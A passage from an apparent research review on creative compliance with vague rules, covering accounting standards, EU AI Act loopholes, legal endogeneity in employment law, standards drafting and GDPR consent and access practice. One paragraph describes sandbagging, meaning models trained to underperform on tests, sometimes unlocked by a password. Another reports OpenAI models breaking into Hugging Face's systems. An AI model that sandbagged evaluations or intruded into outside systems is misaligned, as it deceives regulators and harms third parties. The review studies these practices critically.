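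The panel had reason to be cautious, because a defeat in court would have encouraged imitators and a company might have demanded compensation for damage to its reputation. One regulator said that "a daft judge can kill a standard". McBarnet also sees a case for leaving a broad power untested, because firms may take more care when they can't tell how it will be applied. In Calfee and Craswell's model, this effect weakens as enforcement becomes less likely. McBarnet likewise warns that a power soon stops deterring anyone if the regulator never uses it.

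Firms also got round the new definition of a subsidiary. The Companies Act 1989 replaced the narrow tests with a catch-all covering any business that the parent had a "participating interest" in and actually exercised control over. Legislators refused to define these words further because they did not want to give firms new wording to exploit. Companies responded with the "deadlocked joint venture", in which two companies each took half of a business and claimed that neither actually controlled it, so it stayed out of both companies' accounts.

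McBarnet concludes that new laws won't end creative compliance unless attitudes to law change as well. Her cases show convincingly how the devices worked, but not how many companies the principles deterred, since a company that decides against an orphan subsidiary leaves no evidence of that decision.

### What accounting research found

Accounting researchers have tested whether precise standards are easier to game, and they often use the old American standard on leases as an example. *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards* (Nelson, 2002) explains that a company had to treat a lease much like a purchase, with the asset and the debt on its balance sheet, if the lease ran for at least 75% of the asset's useful life. A company could therefore avoid that test by setting the lease at 74%. *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting* (Hunter, Rose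 and colleagues) cites 1988 research which found that companies that had relied heavily on purchase-like leases shifted to off-balance-sheet leases after the standard came in.

*Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions* (Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley, 2002) provides the most detailed field evidence. It covers 515 attempts by clients to manage their reported earnings, as described by 253 auditors at one large firm. It counts a standard as precise if the standard used a numerical threshold or specifically allowed or forbade the treatment. An attempt was structured if the client changed the timing or nature of a contract, transaction or activity, and unstructured if the client only stretched a judgement or an estimate. The table shows how often the auditor made the client correct its accounts.

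| | Unstructured attempts | Structured attempts | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise standard | 115 of 292 (39%) | 7 of 21 (33%) | 122 of 313 (39%) |
| Precise standard | 97 of 156 (62%) | 7 of 46 (15%) | 104 of 202 (51%) |

When clients had restructured a transaction to meet a precise standard, auditors nearly always accepted the result. Clients also restructured more often under precise standards, in 23% of attempts compared with 7% under imprecise ones. This fits McBarnet's account. But auditors corrected more attempts overall under precise standards, because they could point to the rule when a client had ignored or overlooked it.

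Under imprecise standards, most clients chose a favourable estimate instead of restructuring anything, and the auditor often accepted it because it was impossible to prove wrong. The developer of the CV program is in a similar position under Article 15. It has little reason to redesign its product to avoid the word "appropriate" when it can comply minimally by using a lenient accuracy measure. An inspector may find minimal compliance no easier to stop than gaming.

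The survey is limited because the auditors chose which cases to recall, could describe only attempts they had noticed, and reported few structured cases. They may also have mistaken well-built schemes for ordinary business, in which case the true share of structured attempts is higher than the survey found.

Experiments don't rely on people's memories. *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two in which chief financial officers decided how to classify a lease. Those who applied the less precise standard reported less aggressively and agreed with one another more. The greater agreement is surprising because critics of broad principles expect everyone to read them differently. A strong audit committee (the board members who oversee the accounts) led officers to report less aggressively under the precise standard, but made no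 difference under the imprecise one. Hunter and colleagues attribute the less aggressive reporting under the imprecise standard to worry about justifying an aggressive choice to regulators, which is harder without a clear threshold to point to.

The effect depends on what the decision-maker stands to gain. Hunter and colleagues gave a similar lease case to 135 experienced preparers of accounts, over half of them chief financial officers, and varied both the precision of the standard and the pay scheme. When pay rewarded short-term results, the precise standard led to more inflated earnings than the imprecise one, as in the earlier study. The reverse was true when pay rewarded long-term results. An AI company racing to release a product looks more like the short-term case, although nobody has run this experiment on AI developers.

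By contrast, Nelson reviews several experiments in which auditors were more willing to accept a client's aggressive accounts when the standard was vague. In one, audit managers and partners generally enforced an accounting treatment if past cases all supported it, but tended to let the client choose if the cases conflicted. In another, tax advisers who had to meet a stricter standard read the evidence more generously and ended up just as aggressive as before.

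These findings are compatible because they concern people with different jobs. A vague standard may make a finance chief more careful about what to propose, but also make it harder for the auditor to refuse. Nelson recommends combining vigorous enforcement with standards too imprecise to offer a safe harbour. The record of the British review panel suggests that enforcement is the harder of the two to get. Under the AI Act, most providers of listed high-risk systems will check their own products, so no auditor will be there to reject a generous reading of the rules before those products are sold.

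### Three routes around the AI Act

Cunningham (2007), in *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems"*, warns against labelling whole legal systems as based on rules or on principles. The AI Act mixes the two. Its requirements for high-risk systems are mostly vague, but it determines who is covered through definitions, exemptions, dates and a training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. McBarnet's account and the accounting evidence both suggest that firms will focus their restructuring on the provisions that determine who is covered.

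Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, searched the Act for strategies that follow the letter of the law, defeat its purpose and benefit the firm. They cite estimates that compliance costs up to €400,000 for some systems, so the savings could be considerable. They sort the strategies by how much of the Act a firm escapes. It can try to leave the law's scope altogether, qualify for an exemption, or fall into a category with lighter duties.

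A nominal human reviewer is an example of the first. The Act covers "machine-based" systems with some autonomy. The developer of the CV program could require a recruiter to click "approve" on each shortlist, then argue that the software only advises and a person decides. Yew and colleagues think the Act's definition leaves room for this argument. They also point out that people tend to rely too much on AI advice, so the reviewer may do little to prevent harm.

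The argument looks weak for a CV program. The Act's definition lists "recommendations" among the outputs of an AI system, and Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so lawmakers clearly expected people to work alongside them. In a more elaborate version, the software and the reviewer are both outside the EU, and only the reviewer's decision enters it. The Act applies to foreign providers when their system's output is used in the EU, but the developer would claim that the output was the reviewer's, not the system's. The Act's preamble mentions preventing this kind of circumvention, which would count against the developer in court. An inspector could also ask how often the reviewer had rejected a shortlist.

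The open-source exemption gives firms a more promising way to do this. A provider of a general-purpose model without systemic risk is exempt from most of the documentation duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its parameters, architecture and usage information. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. Lawmakers granted the exemption because open models help others do research and build products. But a developer could qualify for it while publishing a model that hardly anyone else can afford to run, or that lacks the safety filters others would need before offering it in Europe. Yew and colleagues compare the abuse of exemptions to Japanese whaling, which killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research.

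The training-compute threshold offers the clearest example of how a firm can choose a lighter category. A developer that had planned to use 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold for systemic risk, could stop at 0.99 × 10²⁵. It would use a tenth less computation, probably lose little capability, and avoid the presumption of systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Yew and colleagues suggest that a developer could also use a large model to train a smaller one that performs almost as well (distillation), or spread training over so many devices that it can plausibly say it doesn't know the total.

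A developer that stays below the threshold may still face the systemic-risk rules, because the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. Developers also have reasons to train small models that have nothing to do with the rules, such as their being cheaper to run. A cluster of models trained with just under 10²⁵ operations would therefore be stronger evidence of avoidance than a general trend towards smaller models.

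Yew and colleagues also list "sandbagging", which means training a model to do badly on tests so that it seems less capable than it is. Researchers have trained models to change their test performance when given a password, which shows that sandbagging is technically possible. But Yew and colleagues compare it to Volkswagen's device for cheating emissions tests, which was illegal. A developer that deceived the AI Office this way would also break the law, so sandbagging fits poorly in a list of lawful strategies.

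Developers could also exploit the exemption for high-risk systems already on sale, which the 2026 amendment widened. A developer could rush to make a first sale just before the requirements start, then keep every update small enough to call insignificant.

Yew and colleagues hope that technical standards will close many of these loopholes, for example by specifying how to count computation when many devices share the training. A precise counting method would help with honest mistakes, but McBarnet's evidence suggests it would also let developers work out how to arrange their training so that less of it counts.

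### What firms have done so far

Most of this taxonomy is conjecture. Yew and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that little such behaviour had been documented under the AI Act, and they supported their predictions mainly with cases from other laws. Their closest evidence on the human reviewer concerns Workday, a recruiting software company that had proposed AI policies covering only AI that is a "controlling" factor in an important decision. A vendor could avoid such a policy by having a person make the final click. But Workday was lobbying over future rules, and the example doesn't show that it changed a product to escape an existing one.

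Evidence from 2026 is still thin. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, for explicit references to the AI Act. The search covered more than four million description pages, a million discussions and 73 million records of changes, up to September 2026. After two people read the matches and removed the false ones, just over 1,500 remained.

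Some developers said on their pages that the Act did not apply to them because their model was not general-purpose. Others said they complied, or told users that compliance was the users' responsibility. The statements were mostly about who was responsible, and seldom about how anyone had met a duty. This could be symbolic compliance, or small developers may just not know what the law requires of them.

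We can't tell from the study how many claims of non-applicability were false. Many models on the platform do one narrow task, and their developers may be right that the duties for general-purpose models don't cover them. It is also unclear how many developers were deliberately exploiting the open-source exemption. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 37.8% of models on the platform declared a machine-readable licence. A developer carefully exploiting the exemption would surely have started with the licence, so much of this looks like neglect. A company skilfully gaming the Act would also have little reason to mention it on a public page.

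Models that companies keep for their own use raise a different question of scope. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the AI Act because they never released it. If in-house models did fall outside the Act, a developer could use its most capable model for its own research without the duties that a public release would bring. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI later reported that a research model available only inside the company had played the broadest confirmed role. The incident shows that an unreleased model can do damage outside the company, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI was gaming the Act, because OpenAI may have kept the model internal for unrelated reasons, such as unfinished testing or cost.

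The late deadlines may explain much of the silence. The high-risk requirements don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so a hiring-software company has had little reason yet to invent a nominal reviewer. Developers of general-purpose models have had more reason since August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine them.

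## Who ends up deciding what a vague rule means?

Firms that engage in creative compliance arrange their affairs so that a rule doesn't apply to them, but firms can also change what the rule means. If a law says only that employers must not discriminate, or that an AI system must be accurate to an "appropriate" level, firms have to adopt some practice before any court has ruled. When courts and regulators later have to decide what the law requires, they may look at what respectable firms already do and adopt those practices as the meaning of the law. The sociologist and legal scholar Lauren Edelman called this process legal endogeneity.

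### How grievance procedures became a defence

Edelman developed the theory from US employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work in very general terms and did not tell employers which policies or procedures to adopt. *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, Dobbin's 2018 review of Edelman's book *Working Law*, describes how personnel managers and consultants then offered employers written policies, complaint procedures, training and formal performance reviews. They had a reason to exaggerate the legal danger, because frightened employers bought more of what they sold.

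The new procedures spread until most large employers had them. Employers' lawyers then cited them in court as evidence that their clients did not discriminate. Judges at first mentioned grievance procedures occasionally in their decisions, then began to treat them as relevant. In two decisions in 1998, the Supreme Court accepted such procedures as part of a defence against some harassment claims. The defence required employers to take reasonable care, but Dobbin thinks it allowed judges to check only that a procedure existed and ignore evidence of widespread harassment.

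Employers also had more control over which cases reached a judgment. A worker usually sues once, but a large company is in court repeatedly, so its lawyers can settle the cases that might set a precedent against it and fight the ones that might set a precedent in its favour. Edelman found that workers' own lawyers advised clients to drop cases when the employer produced a diversity programme, even an empty one.

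Symbolic compliance can become the accepted meaning of a law without anyone planning it or acting in bad faith. A personnel manager may sincerely believe in a complaints procedure, and a judge who has seen the same procedure at every well-run company may take it as a sign of fairness.

### How often judges deferred

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the theory in *When organizations rule* (2011). They took every fiftieth federal court opinion on discrimination from a legal database, 1,024 opinions in all from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students recorded how the judge treated 45 kinds of policy, office and procedure. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, used the same data to study which side won the cases.

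Judges "deferred" if they treated a policy as evidence that the company had not discriminated, without examining whether the policy was adequate or despite strong evidence that it wasn't. In one case, an appeals court faulted a dismissed worker for not using the company's grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be useless. In another, a woman said her supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy required her to complain first to that supervisor and did not promise protection from retaliation. The court acknowledged both defects but still ruled for the company, saying that "any reasonable policy will do".

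Trial judges deferred to at least one policy in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in over 35% by 1999. Krieger and colleagues found no deference in appeals court opinions before 1980, but found it in almost 30% of them by the mid-1990s.

Workers won at least part of their case in 43% of the opinions. The study estimates that this chance would fall to about 20% if the judge deferred to one policy, and to about 19% if the judge examined one and found it adequate. Deference therefore helped the employer nearly as much as approval after examination, and judges deferred to almost twice as many policies as they examined and approved. The effect was larger for liberal judges, who otherwise favoured workers more.

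These figures don't prove that deference decided the cases, because a judge who had already decided for the employer might have mentioned the policy to make the decision look better. Krieger and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this explains everything. The pattern remained when they compared opinions by the same judge. It also remained in 450 opinions on employers' requests to end a case without a trial, where the law forbids judges to draw inferences against the worker. A judge trying to disguise a decision would probably not have chosen a method that the Supreme Court had prohibited.

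But neither check accounts for the strength of the worker's case. A judge who finds a claim weak on other grounds may mention the employer's policy without examining it, and the study would count that as deference followed by a win for the employer. The coding also doesn't show whether a policy worked, so judges may sometimes have deferred to effective ones. The rise in deference is better established than its effect on who won. Krieger and colleagues reply that the direction of causation matters little for the theory, since employers who read these opinions will conclude either way that an ineffective policy protects them.

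In the 2011 study, judges deferred more readily when they had to infer an employer's intent from indirect evidence than in harassment cases, even though the Supreme Court had made grievance procedures formally relevant to harassment. They seem to have relied on procedures most when they could not observe what they had to judge. An inspector who visits the developer of the CV program will be in a similar position, because the inspector can read the quality manual but can't see how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

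### Cosmetic compliance

The employers Edelman studied mostly drifted into symbolic compliance. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) describes a more calculating kind. In many fields, US law reduces or removes a company's liability if the company can show that it had an "effective" internal compliance programme. The outward signs of one, such as a code of conduct and a training course, are easy to imitate, and a court can't easily tell afterwards whether the programme worked. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore pay for the code and the training, keep the profit and face a smaller penalty. Managers may also do this at their own company's expense, if they collect the rewards of misconduct and the shareholders bear most of the losses.

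Even an honest company with a good record has to keep adding procedures, because any large organisation will have some violations and the law treats a company harshly if its programme is thinner than its industry's norm. Krawiec cites estimates that US companies were spending $200 million to $300 million a year on diversity training, and that more than 5,000 diversity trainers and consultants were in business in 1995. A company that keeps adding procedures in this way overcomplies with the part of the law that outsiders can see, which may do nothing for the people the law protects.

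Krawiec compares a vague law to an incomplete contract. Legislators leave gaps, and others fill them when the law is implemented and enforced. Companies and the lawyers and consultants who advise them have the most at stake in how the gaps are filled, and they put the most effort into filling them.

The argument rests on other people's research. In 2003 there was little evidence that compliance programmes prevented misconduct, which is a good reason for courts not to reward them automatically. The research gives weaker support to the claim that they don't prevent it, partly because "compliance programme" covers so many different things. Krieger and colleagues cite later work by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006), which found that plans with concrete goals, for which someone held the employer accountable, increased the number of women and minorities in management, while diversity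 training and diversity evaluations did little. An AI developer's rule that a bad test result stops a release resembles those plans, and an annual course on responsible AI resembles the diversity training.

### The dispute over privacy

Privacy scholars have disagreed about whether vague duties must end this way. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed nine corporate chief privacy officers in the US whom others in the field had identified as leaders. American privacy law looked weak on paper because it was a patchwork of rules for particular industries. But the Federal Trade Commission could act against any "unfair or deceptive" practice, and it kept applying those words more broadly. New state laws also forced companies to tell customers about data breaches, so a breach could quickly become a scandal.

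The officers said this had changed their job. They could not satisfy the regulator by following a list, so they tried to predict what customers would expect and what the Commission would object to next. Senior managers needed these predictions, which gave the officers access to decisions about products and strategy.

For their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Bamberger and Mulligan extended the interviews to Germany, Britain, France and Spain. They found influential privacy officers in Germany as well, where the law required many companies to appoint one and protected the officer's independence. In France and Spain, where companies had to register their databases and meet detailed formal requirements, privacy work consisted more of paperwork. They concluded that an open-ended duty can strengthen the people inside a company who care about the duty's purpose, provided an active regulator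 backs it.

Ari Waldman reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) and *Industry Unbound* (2021), which apply Edelman's theory to privacy. Waldman interviewed engineers, lawyers and privacy staff in the technology industry, and people at compliance software vendors. Waldman argues that the lawyers turned a duty to protect people into a duty to protect the company from lawsuits and fines, and that the vendors then turned the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, into forms and dashboards. Engineers often had little contact with the privacy office, and many thought privacy meant security or giving users a notice to accept.

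The two sides interviewed different people. Bamberger and Mulligan asked privacy officers with outstanding reputations about their own work. These officers know how they won influence over their company's decisions, but they have an interest in describing it as large, and they may not know what happened to their advice at lower levels of the company. Waldman interviewed people at those levels, who could report whether anyone had consulted the privacy office before a product went out. Neither sample was random. Bamberger and Mulligan can show that a vague duty sometimes gives a privacy officer real standing, and Waldman can show how the content of that duty may disappear before it reaches the product. They can't show how often either happens, or whether users' data was any safer as a result.

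Both accounts could describe the same company, with a respected privacy officer in the boardroom and an engineer filling in a template. The law also changed between the two projects. The GDPR contains open-ended duties, but it also requires records of processing and written impact assessments, the kind of duty that Bamberger and Mulligan associated with paperwork. Waldman's checklists may therefore partly reflect the GDPR's detailed provisions rather than its vague ones. Bamberger and Mulligan's most useful disagreement with Edelman concerns the regulator. American judges mostly waited for cases and accepted what employers' lawyers showed them, while the Federal Trade Commission kept changing which practices it would accept.

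### Who writes the AI standards

The AI Act gives firms a faster way to get their own practices recognised in law than American employers had. Grievance procedures took more than thirty years to get from personnel offices to the Supreme Court. An AI company's testing practice can become a harmonised standard, which carries a presumption of conformity, within a few years of an employee proposing it to a committee. California's SB 53 offers a similar way to do this by referring to "industry-consensus best practices", because if the industry agrees on a weak practice, a developer can cite that agreement.

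CEN and CENELEC write the AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. The national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, send delegations and hold the votes. These bodies nominate most of the experts who draft the texts, and the experts' employers usually pay for their time. Organisations that represent consumers, workers and small businesses at the European level can take part and comment but have no vote.

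In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 committee members, of whom 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four each. The group campaigns against corporate influence, and its headcount is a crude measure of that influence, since a consultant may have no client with a stake in the outcome and a company's engineer may argue for a strict test. The count also doesn't measure voting power, which belongs to the national bodies. But drafting takes years of meetings, and an organisation that can pay four people to attend will have more chances to shape a clause than a consumer group that can spare one person for a few days a month.

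Delays in writing the standards may have reduced the number of people who decide what the rules mean. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts, and to allow publication without a further formal vote after a successful consultation of the national bodies. Dropping the vote saved time but removed one of the later chances for outsiders to object.

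The membership figures can't show who won which argument. A researcher would have to follow a requirement through successive drafts and link the changes to a company's comments to establish influence, but the committee does most of its work in private. A researcher with access could start with Article 15 and check whether an early draft required developers to report how many suitable applicants a program misses and, if so, who asked to remove the requirement.

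### Who drafted the Code of Practice

The drafting of the Code of Practice was more open. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead it, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment on three published drafts. Providers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops with these experts. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, argued in *Coded for privileged access* (2025) that this gave the big developers an advantage over civil society groups, which often had to compete for attention in large online meetings.

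One change looks like a gain for the companies. The second draft required every provider of a systemic-risk model to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks for providers to consider, and it is not among the four risks that the final Code singles out. The drafters may have had other reasons for the change, since the Act ties systemic risk to the most capable models and weak models can discriminate as much as strong ones. The companies also lost on some points. The final safety chapter generally requires providers to bring in independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, although some developers had objected to outside testing. The record is consistent with the companies having influenced the Code, but it is far from showing that they wrote their own rules.

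Defenders of company participation are partly right that the drafters need what firms know. People who have built hiring programs know which test sets give misleading results and which records a system can't produce. Without them, a committee might write a procedure that no developer could carry out, or one that a program could pass by shortlisting nobody.

However, knowing how to measure errors doesn't qualify anyone to say how many are acceptable. The applicants whom the program rejects have as good a claim to an opinion on that as its engineers. A committee could take the companies' advice on measurement and let others set the acceptable level, but the two decisions can't be fully separated, because whoever chooses the measure also decides part of what counts as good enough. In the earlier example, the ordinary accuracy measure made a useless CV program look almost as good as a useful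 one.

### Can negotiating the meaning be useful?

In *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about the same process. They argue that nobody can remove all the uncertainty from the AI Act in advance, and that a limited amount is necessary because regulators can't know what "sufficient" oversight or robustness involves until someone has tried to build it. The bathtub in the title is a diagram by the sociologist James Coleman. Applied to the Act, it shows legal pressure passing down from the Commission to firms, and evidence about what works passing back up through national authorities, the AI Office and standards bodies, which collect and filter it.

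The main example is a small firm developing recruitment software. If the firm checks its own product, it has to interpret the law alone, and most of what it learns stays inside the company. The firm could instead join a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which an authority advises it during development and testing. The firm proposes a design and a way of testing it, the authority responds with its reading of the law, and they repeat this until they agree, for now, on what is enough. They then write a joint report that other firms and authorities can use.

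The evidence so far comes mostly from workshops. In one described by Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, companies, civil society groups and technical experts worked through the Act's human oversight requirement. The participants saw the vague wording as a problem but valued the room it left for different points of view. In another project, Open Loop, more than fifty companies tried out draft requirements and recommended changes to them. Open Loop is a programme of Meta, which the Act was going to regulate, so it is hard to tell how much of the project was learning and how much was lobbying.

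Deckenbrunnen and colleagues acknowledge this danger, warning that firms with more money and expertise may steer standards towards what is convenient to build and sell. They also warn that writing detailed standards too early could fix one group's interpretation and encourage firms to tick boxes. They propose a common core of methods without detailed metrics and thresholds for every use. That would suit a field that changes quickly, but the developer of the CV program would still have no numerical threshold to meet.

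The paper is theoretical and reports no sandbox that changed an authority's interpretation. Two of its authors also helped to design one of the two software tools it recommends for running sandboxes. Its account is close to Edelman's, since in both a firm's practice becomes part of the law. The outcome depends on whether anyone tests the practice first. Krieger and colleagues did not object when judges examined an employer's policy and found it adequate. A sandbox report on the CV program could likewise record how many suitable applicants the program missed in testing, which would give the next authority something to check. If the report recorded only that the developer had a risk-management procedure, other developers would learn to have one too.

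## How did firms carry out the GDPR's consent and access rules?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018, two years after lawmakers adopted it. It covers any organisation that handles people's personal data in the EU or offers them services there, and fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Like the AI Act, it leaves much to firms' judgment. Firms must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures", account for "the state of the art", and explain what they do in "clear and plain language". If they rely on a person's consent, it must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous".

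Anyone can read a company's privacy policy, click on its cookie banner or ask it for a copy of their own data, and researchers have done all three on a large scale. Outsiders can't easily see how a company stores data or what it spends on security.

### Longer privacy policies

Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, checked the 500 most popular websites in each of the 28 member states, more than 6,500 in all, before and after the GDPR began to apply. The share with a privacy policy rose from 79.6% to 84.5%. Half of the sites updated their policies in the last weeks before the deadline, although they had two years to prepare. The average policy grew from 2,145 words in March 2016 to 3,603 in late May 2018. The sites used about as many outside tracking services as before, an average of 3.5 each. Only 37 sites switched to asking for explicit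 consent before tracking anyone.

*The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2018) used software to compare old and new versions of 6,278 English-language privacy policies. The EU policies had become 35% longer. About 25% became more specific about the firm's practices, but almost 23% became less specific, apparently because some firms covered more practices in vaguer words. On seven requirements taken from the British regulator's guidance, an average of 15% of EU policies improved and 10% got worse.

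Most of this looks like minimal compliance. The GDPR lists what a policy must contain, such as contact details, purposes and how long the firm keeps the data, so a lawyer can add a paragraph for each item. It also says the policy must be concise, which is much harder to check, and policies mostly became less concise. The law requires more information, so the extra length isn't evidence of gaming the rules. A long policy that honestly describes unchanged tracking may satisfy the transparency rule, but whether the firm may track people at all depends mainly on consent.

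### What the first banners offered

Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser, and advertisers use them to follow people from site to site. Another EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, has required consent for non-essential cookies since a 2009 amendment. Many firms ignored this rule. *Uncovering the Flop of the EU Cookie Law* (2017) found that 65% of European websites let trackers set profiling cookies before the visitor had consented.

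The GDPR tightened the wording on consent and raised fines. In Degeling and colleagues' sample, the share of sites with a cookie banner rose from 46% to 62% between January and late May 2018. Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners*, attribute this rise to panic about fines, since the legal requirements for websites had hardly changed. Regulators then did little about online tracking for several years.

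Most early consent banners gave visitors no real choice. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,000 banners from August 2018. Of these, 28% had no options and another 68% had only a button such as "OK".

They then tested the effect of banner design by showing different banners to 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. Some banners had a separate box for each type of cookie or each outside company. Fewer than 0.1% of visitors allowed everything when the boxes were empty, compared with about 30% of mobile users and 10% of desktop users when the site had ticked them in advance. Cookiebot, a company that sells banner software, supplied records of three million decisions on 2,000 other sites. Among people who made a choice on those sites, 99% accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked and 6% when they were empty. A publisher that relied on targeted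 advertising therefore had a lot to lose from a fair banner.

An earlier study with the same lead author as the 2025 survey, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, measured how many banners met a legal minimum. In September 2019 a program visited the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK and collected 680 banners made by five leading vendors. The researchers set three conditions:

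- The visitor has to do something that clearly signals consent.
- Refusing everything takes no more clicks than accepting everything.
- No optional box is ticked in advance.

Only 11.8% of the banners met all three. A third of the banners treated scrolling, closing the banner or simply arriving at the site as consent, and 56% had optional boxes ticked in advance. Half had no button for refusing everything, and the rest usually put it on a second screen. In an experiment with 40 people in the US, removing the reject button from the first screen raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, but the 2025 survey cites three later studies that found increases of 13, 19 and 30 points.

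Putting the reject button on a second screen is an example of gaming, because the firm can say that visitors are free to refuse while knowing that few will look for the button. Firms that used pre-ticked boxes were not obeying even the letter of the law, since the GDPR's preamble states that such boxes do not count as consent.

None of these researchers had a company's internal emails, so they inferred each design's purpose from the design itself, its measured effect and who profits from it. In *Circumvention by design* (2020), Soe, Nordberg and colleagues manually checked the consent notices of 300 news sites and concluded that the designs circumvented the law's intent. They found manipulative designs on 297 of the 300, according to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of such research. It seems fairly safe to infer that somebody wanted visitors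 to click "accept", but it is less clear who. Nouwens and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that the site might have chosen the design, the vendor might have encouraged it, or the site might never have updated an old version.

### Consent that nobody gave

A banner can also look correct but record the wrong choice. In *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, Matte, Bielova and Santos (2019) studied banners that use a technical framework from IAB Europe, a trade association for online advertising. These banners store the visitor's choice as a short code that lists the permitted purposes and companies. Advertisers on the page request the code before they use the visitor's data, and the researchers wrote a program that makes the same request.

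The researchers found 1,426 sites with such banners. On 141 of them (10%), the code recorded consent before the visitor clicked anything. They then refused consent by hand on 508 sites that allowed it, and 27 of these (5%) still recorded full consent.

Recording a "yes" from someone who said "no" breaks the law on any reading, as well as the framework's own rules, so it isn't creative compliance. It is either a deliberate violation or a mistake, and the pattern suggests that a good part of it was a mistake. In the sample that the researchers tested by hand, 37 of the 50 sites with a banner from the vendor OneTrust recorded consent too early, compared with 6 of the 174 that used its competitor Quantcast. A bad setting in one product would produce such a gap, whereas if hundreds of publishers had each decided to cheat, the cases would probably be spread more evenly between vendors.

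Pages sent more requests to trackers after a visitor refused consent (29 on average) than before the visitor had answered (23), which also suggests careless engineering. Matte and colleagues suspect that some advertising scripts wait until the banner has recorded an answer, then load even if the answer was no.

The researchers call all of these cases "suspected violations" and hold publishers and vendors jointly responsible. They could see what the banner stored, but not why. A firm has little reason to look for an error that earns it money, so even an innocent mistake can last a long time.

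### Replies to access requests

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them, and the organisation normally has a month to reply. Researchers have tested compliance by sending requests and recording the responses.

*GDPR: When the Right to Access Personal Data Becomes a Threat* (2020) covers about 341 organisations, nearly all leading websites in their category. The researchers could not get their data from 36% of them. Of those that dealt with the request, 89% met the deadline, and the average reply took 16 days. But many sent files that were hard to interpret and did not explain how they were structured. Almost half of the organisations that handled the request had weaknesses that could expose users' data, for example in how they checked the requester's identity. These weaknesses are clearly errors, since a company gains nothing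 by sending a customer's data to a stranger.

For *Why IP-based Subject Access Requests Are Denied?* (2021), researchers asked 109 organisations for the data linked to an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Only 62 responded. IP addresses count as personal data in the EU, but several people may share one. A failure to respond is hard to interpret because a company might honestly doubt that the person writing is the person in its records, or it might use that doubt as an excuse.

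Problems with access requests have persisted. Pöhn, Mörsdorf and Hommel (2023), in *Needle in the Haystack*, found that five years after the GDPR took effect, some websites still compiled the data by hand, which made people wait longer, and a few sent no data at all. Pöhn and Gruschka (2025), in *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses*, found that none of the major online services they studied met every requirement. As with privacy policies, firms did better at meeting requirements anyone can check, such as deadlines, than at providing responses people could understand.

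### How the reject button spread

The GDPR requires consent to be freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give, but it doesn't mention a reject button. By late 2019, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had said in guidance that a banner does not comply if it emphasises "agree" over "reject" or hides the refusal behind "more information". An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice had written that the two options should appear "on an equal footing". The Court's own ruling, in October 2019, concerned pre-ticked boxes, which it found invalid under both the old law and the GDPR.

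National regulators disagreed on the details. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Italian authority as saying that a visitor's first action on a site may count as consent but never as refusal. Closing a banner counts as a refusal in France but not in Sweden. The Danish authority objects to green buttons, while most others have not stated a view on colour.

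The French regulator, CNIL, published a recommendation on cookies in 2020 and gave firms until March 2021 to follow it. On 31 December 2021 it penalised Google and Meta for not putting a reject button on the same screen as "accept". Google's fine was €150 million, according to *Cookiescanner* (2023). In April 2022 Google announced a new banner, which it introduced across the EU.

Dimova and colleagues studied how other sites reacted by replaying archived versions of 2,479 sites in 30 countries that had shown a banner throughout 2018–2024. The table lists their figures beside those of Utz and colleagues and the two studies led by Nouwens.

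| Date | Sample | What counted | Share of banners |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | 1,000 banners on popular EU sites | Simple choice between accepting and declining | 3.2% |
| September 2018 | 2,479 sites in 30 countries | Reject option on any screen | 2.9% |
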